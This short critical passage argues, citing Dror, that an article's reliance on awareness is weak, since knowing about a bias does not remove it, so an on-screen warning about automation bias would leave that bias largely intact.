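The article's emphasis on awareness is also a weak point. Dror argues that people can't remove a bias by knowing about it and trying harder, and that the effort can strengthen it. If Dror is right, a provider that only adds an on-screen warning about automation bias would leave the bias largely intact.
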